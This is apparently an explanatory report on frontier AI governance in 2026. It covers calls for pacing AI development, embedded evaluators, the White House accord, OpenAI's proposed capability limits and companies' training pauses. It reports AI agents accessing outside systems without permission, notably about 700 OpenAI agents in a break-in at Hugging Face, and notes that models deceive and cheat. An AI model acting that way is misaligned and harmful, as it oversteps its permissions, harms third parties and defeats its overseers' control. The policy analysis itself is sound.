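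OpenAI's claim to have the stronger guardrails is perhaps better evidence that the refusal had some value. OpenAI would have had little reason to compare its limits with Anthropic's if its staff and customers did not care about such limits. The claim could also reduce what Anthropic gains. Outsiders cannot inspect how a model is used in classified work, so they may not be able to tell whose limits are stricter. If they mistook a firm with weak limits for a careful one half the time, the careful firm's advantage would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, too little to cover the cost of care even without a Pentagon penalty.

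## July to December 2026: Developers ask for limits on all of them

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that one company stopping alone would achieve little. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on every frontier developer. In the meantime, several companies' AI agents had accessed outside systems without permission, and some of those companies had paused training or testing. The best-known case was in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

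### The staff letter and Amodei's essay

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow the development of frontier AI if that became necessary. Inc. Russia counted 1,178 signatures, including some from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter. The signatories' employers could agree with little sacrifice because the letter asked governments to prepare measures for possible later use, whereas Google's staff in 2018 had asked their employer to give up a contract.

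Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare. He thought the hard part was finding a way to slow down that would neither let the largest developers shut out competitors nor look like collusion.

Collusion can be illegal as well as look bad, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Anthropic had suggested a coordinated, verified pause earlier in the summer, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

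In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

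Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for one, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He estimated that "even an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

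His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

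Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), evaluators from an organisation such as METR would get a desk, a badge, a company laptop and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei modelled this on the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, although Anthropic would choose its own evaluators.

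In the earlier two-developer example, care is worthwhile only if outsiders notice it often enough. Embedded evaluators could help because they would see internal practices that customers cannot. Without someone in that position, a company that slowed down would have to take its rivals' word that they had done the same.

### How the other companies replied

Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. In a second post, quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he welcomed a federal framework but said companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but did not specify what he agreed with.

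Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. He made no promise about evaluators, but pointed to his July proposal for an American standards body, paid for by the industry and supervised by the federal government. It would resemble FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Developers would hand over frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber and biological risks, deception, and how easily users could bypass safeguards. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

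Hassabis's body would be more independent than evaluators chosen by the company they examine. But it would test models shortly before release, when the company may already have been using them internally for months. Amodei's evaluators would be present during training. Combining the two seems better than either alone, and nothing in the proposals prevents it.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with all of them. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected market forces and competition to push companies towards safe models. This is a version of the race to the top, and Zuckerberg trusted it more than Amodei did. The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for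 his view because the agents harmed a third party during an internal test, so OpenAI's customers had no faulty product to reject.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a statement on frontier AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Musk of xAI.

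Trump published the statement as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The first name reflects his choice of vocabulary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The second name is more accurate, because the commitments apply to any company that trains and deploys frontier models, whether or not those models are smarter than people.

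The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four points. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
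- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work; and
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the system and receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The third point does not specify how much access the auditor gets. It gives the auditor no right to read training records, examine models used only inside the company, or publish anything. Business Standard notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. An auditor who visited once a year and read what the company chose to provide might meet the requirement. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated "similar steps" to embedded evaluators, but this overstates the similarity,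 since Anthropic's own promise included employee-like access and a right to publish.

If a company breaks a commitment, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The four points don't include fines, an outside body to hear complaints or a duty to stop training. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary.

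Five of the six companies had also signed the White House commitments of 2023. xAI had not. The two sets of promises overlap surprisingly little:

| Subject | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, 16 by 2024 | Six |
| When companies check models | Before major releases | During training and deployment |
| Role of outsiders | Attack the model to find dangerous behaviour | Assess whether the company's controls work |
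| Oversight inside the company | No specific body | Internal team and board committee |
| Theft of model weights | Protect unreleased weights | Not among the four points |
| Reports to the public | One for each significant new model | Not among the four points |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Yes | Not among the four points |
| Labels on AI-generated sound and images | Yes | Not among the four points |
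| Relation to law | Applies until similar regulation takes effect | Companies say they will act with or without a law |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord improves on the earlier commitments by covering training, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened before release. It also makes specific people at each company responsible for finding and fixing problems. But outsiders can check less of it. Wang and colleagues could score companies on the 2023 promises partly because those included acts the public could see, such as publishing a report, whereas a board committee can meet every month without the public learning what it heard.

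Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are compatible because the accord mainly requires each company to supervise itself.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, an outline for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles:

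1. Developers would assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
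3. Every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The second and fifth principles go well beyond the state laws that Anthropic supported. Anthropic had been hesitant about both state bills that would have barred dangerous releases, and Amodei now wanted regulators to be able to stop training as well. The fifth principle resembles Anthropic's original pledge to pause, except that a regulator would decide when it applied and it would also bind rivals.

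He set no thresholds and suggested leaving them to an agency such as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the renamed American safety institute. The center is small and would need far more staff and money before it could judge whether to halt a training run that might cost a developer billions.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. Suppose, for example, that a company needs 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days. If automation then cut the building time to 10 days, the company could go through 36 generations in a year without the wait, but fewer than four with it.

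A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the automated work becomes. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because older models could keep helping during the wait, and the wait limits only the number of generations, not how much more capable each one is. A regulator would also have to decide which models were "much more capable", and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

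Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed letting companies escape liability by complying with it. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### OpenAI's case for shared limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They argued that AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

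They gave competition as their reason. They wrote that OpenAI was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that common standards would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had made much the same argument at OpenAI in 2019.

They suggested measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Exame gives OpenAI's results as logarithms, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new abilities may appear when the logarithm is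 between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they would be.

Pachocki had presented the idea on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete goal, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). One such goal might be finding an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

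Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal or contractual limit. OpenAI calculated its figures on a fixed sample of its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and results on different data are not comparable. Later stages of training can also make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured after the first stage, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous system. Pachocki acknowledged these problems, which is why he wanted several measures.

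Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies larger gaps. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, what would happen to a company that crossed it, or what governments should do. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure, but he wanted the law to enforce the limits, whereas OpenAI proposed agreed standards. Without a verifier or a penalty, OpenAI's plan has much the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, though a shared threshold would stop each company from choosing an easy threshold for itself.

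### Who slowed down

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if its security and safety work is not ready by then. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, except for safety and security work.

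The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to impose. By the arithmetic above, a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year. Amodei described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

He called the training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, according to a CNBC report that Gupta cites. But the rise might have been unrelated to the delay, since Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software bought from other companies, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

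OpenAI had paused earlier, stopping training of Astra, its most capable model, for a little more than two weeks before the model's limited release in early September. Later that month it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. It also dropped plans to release Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Exame. Giving up a finished model is probably more expensive than starting a new one six weeks late, because the company has already paid for the training.

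| Company | Promised or proposed | Had done by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators with employee-like access | Begun work with evaluators, postponed a training run, started a trial of the 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | Evaluators with employee-like access, shared capability limits | Paused training, shelved a model, published perplexity figures |
| Google | A standards body that could coordinate a slowdown | Released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October |

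OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators in a day, which is the clearest case of a rival openly following Anthropic's example. Mowshowitz writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect and the arrangement is expensive and inconvenient. If so, neither company has fully kept the promise, although both are doing more than the accord requires.

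It is too early to know whether anyone will copy Anthropic's training delay. OpenAI's pauses came before the delay, so they cannot have been a response to it, and OpenAI gave its own safety problems as the reason.

The last of Google's four releases was Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google was releasing a frontier model about once every ten days, although it had proposed a body to coordinate a slowdown. The releases broke no promise, because Hassabis had not offered a delay and Google may have trained the models before September.

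Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing models, saying they wanted to moderate the pace of development, not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. By the end of the month it had paused further general releases of frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

### Motives and power

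David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, questioned Amodei's motives after the September essay. Critics who suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, can point to Anthropic's approaching share sale. They also suspect that leading developers want protection from cheaper competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that if rules are made for companies with "armies of lawyers", incumbents will write them and then keep others out.

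The proposal would burden Anthropic too, and a commercial motive would not make it wrong. Regulators could block Anthropic's training runs, and the company would remain liable for damage even if it followed the rules. Amodei would also exempt smaller companies, but a start-up that caught up with the leaders would come under the same rules just as it became a serious competitor, so the exemption does not fully answer Le Pogam's objection.

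A related objection is that a few companies would be appointing themselves as regulators. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but warned that the frontier "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". The objection applies more to OpenAI's plan, which relies on agreement between developers, than to Amodei's plan for a law. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, thought the pace of research was "too important to be left to the labs".

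Officials could also misuse this power. Le Pogam complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the people who would hold its off switch. The concern is reasonable, given how the Pentagon used its procurement powers against Anthropic earlier in the year. A law could reduce the risk by setting clear procedures, which Amodei wants, and by allowing appeals to a court.

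### Too little, or too much

Others thought Amodei's plan was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wrote that when racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Amodei answered that a pause is infeasible because authoritarian states would not join it, and undesirable because AI will bring great benefits and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz pointed out that the first reason leaves open whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believes AI can be built safely, since the case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on that belief.

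The opposite worry is that the United States would lose its lead to China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei thinks that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers produced two much more capable generations in a year and waited 90 days after each, they would lose about six months in the worst case, which is the whole lead at the lower end of his range. The loss would probably be smaller, because older models and human researchers would keep working during the waits.

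Amodei wants to protect the lead with stricter controls on chip exports, better security against theft, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures make his second step easier to defend in Washington but may make the third harder to achieve. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. China has less reason to join a slowdown if it expects the slowdown to make American dominance permanent. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline does not require either to slow down.

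### Congress and the White House in December

At the start of December, no federal law required a frontier developer to accept evaluators, wait before using a new model for research, or stop training. Amodei had published principles but not a bill. He had also backed three bills aimed at slowing China's progress, including the Chip Security Act.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Supporters of stricter rules do not yet agree on what to pass. Casar and Sanders want to ban superintelligence, while Amodei wants to regulate the path towards it. They must also decide what happens to the state laws. Mowshowitz notes that newer proposals for preemption, unlike the attempts of 2025, at least offer federal rules in return. But he and Amodei both want states to remain free to go further on frontier AI.

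The White House still relies on the voluntary accord. The accord's text allows for turning its four points into law, which would make audits and board committees compulsory without slowing anyone down. A compulsory waiting period would be much harder to reconcile with Trump's view of the race with China. If he vetoed one, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to enact it.
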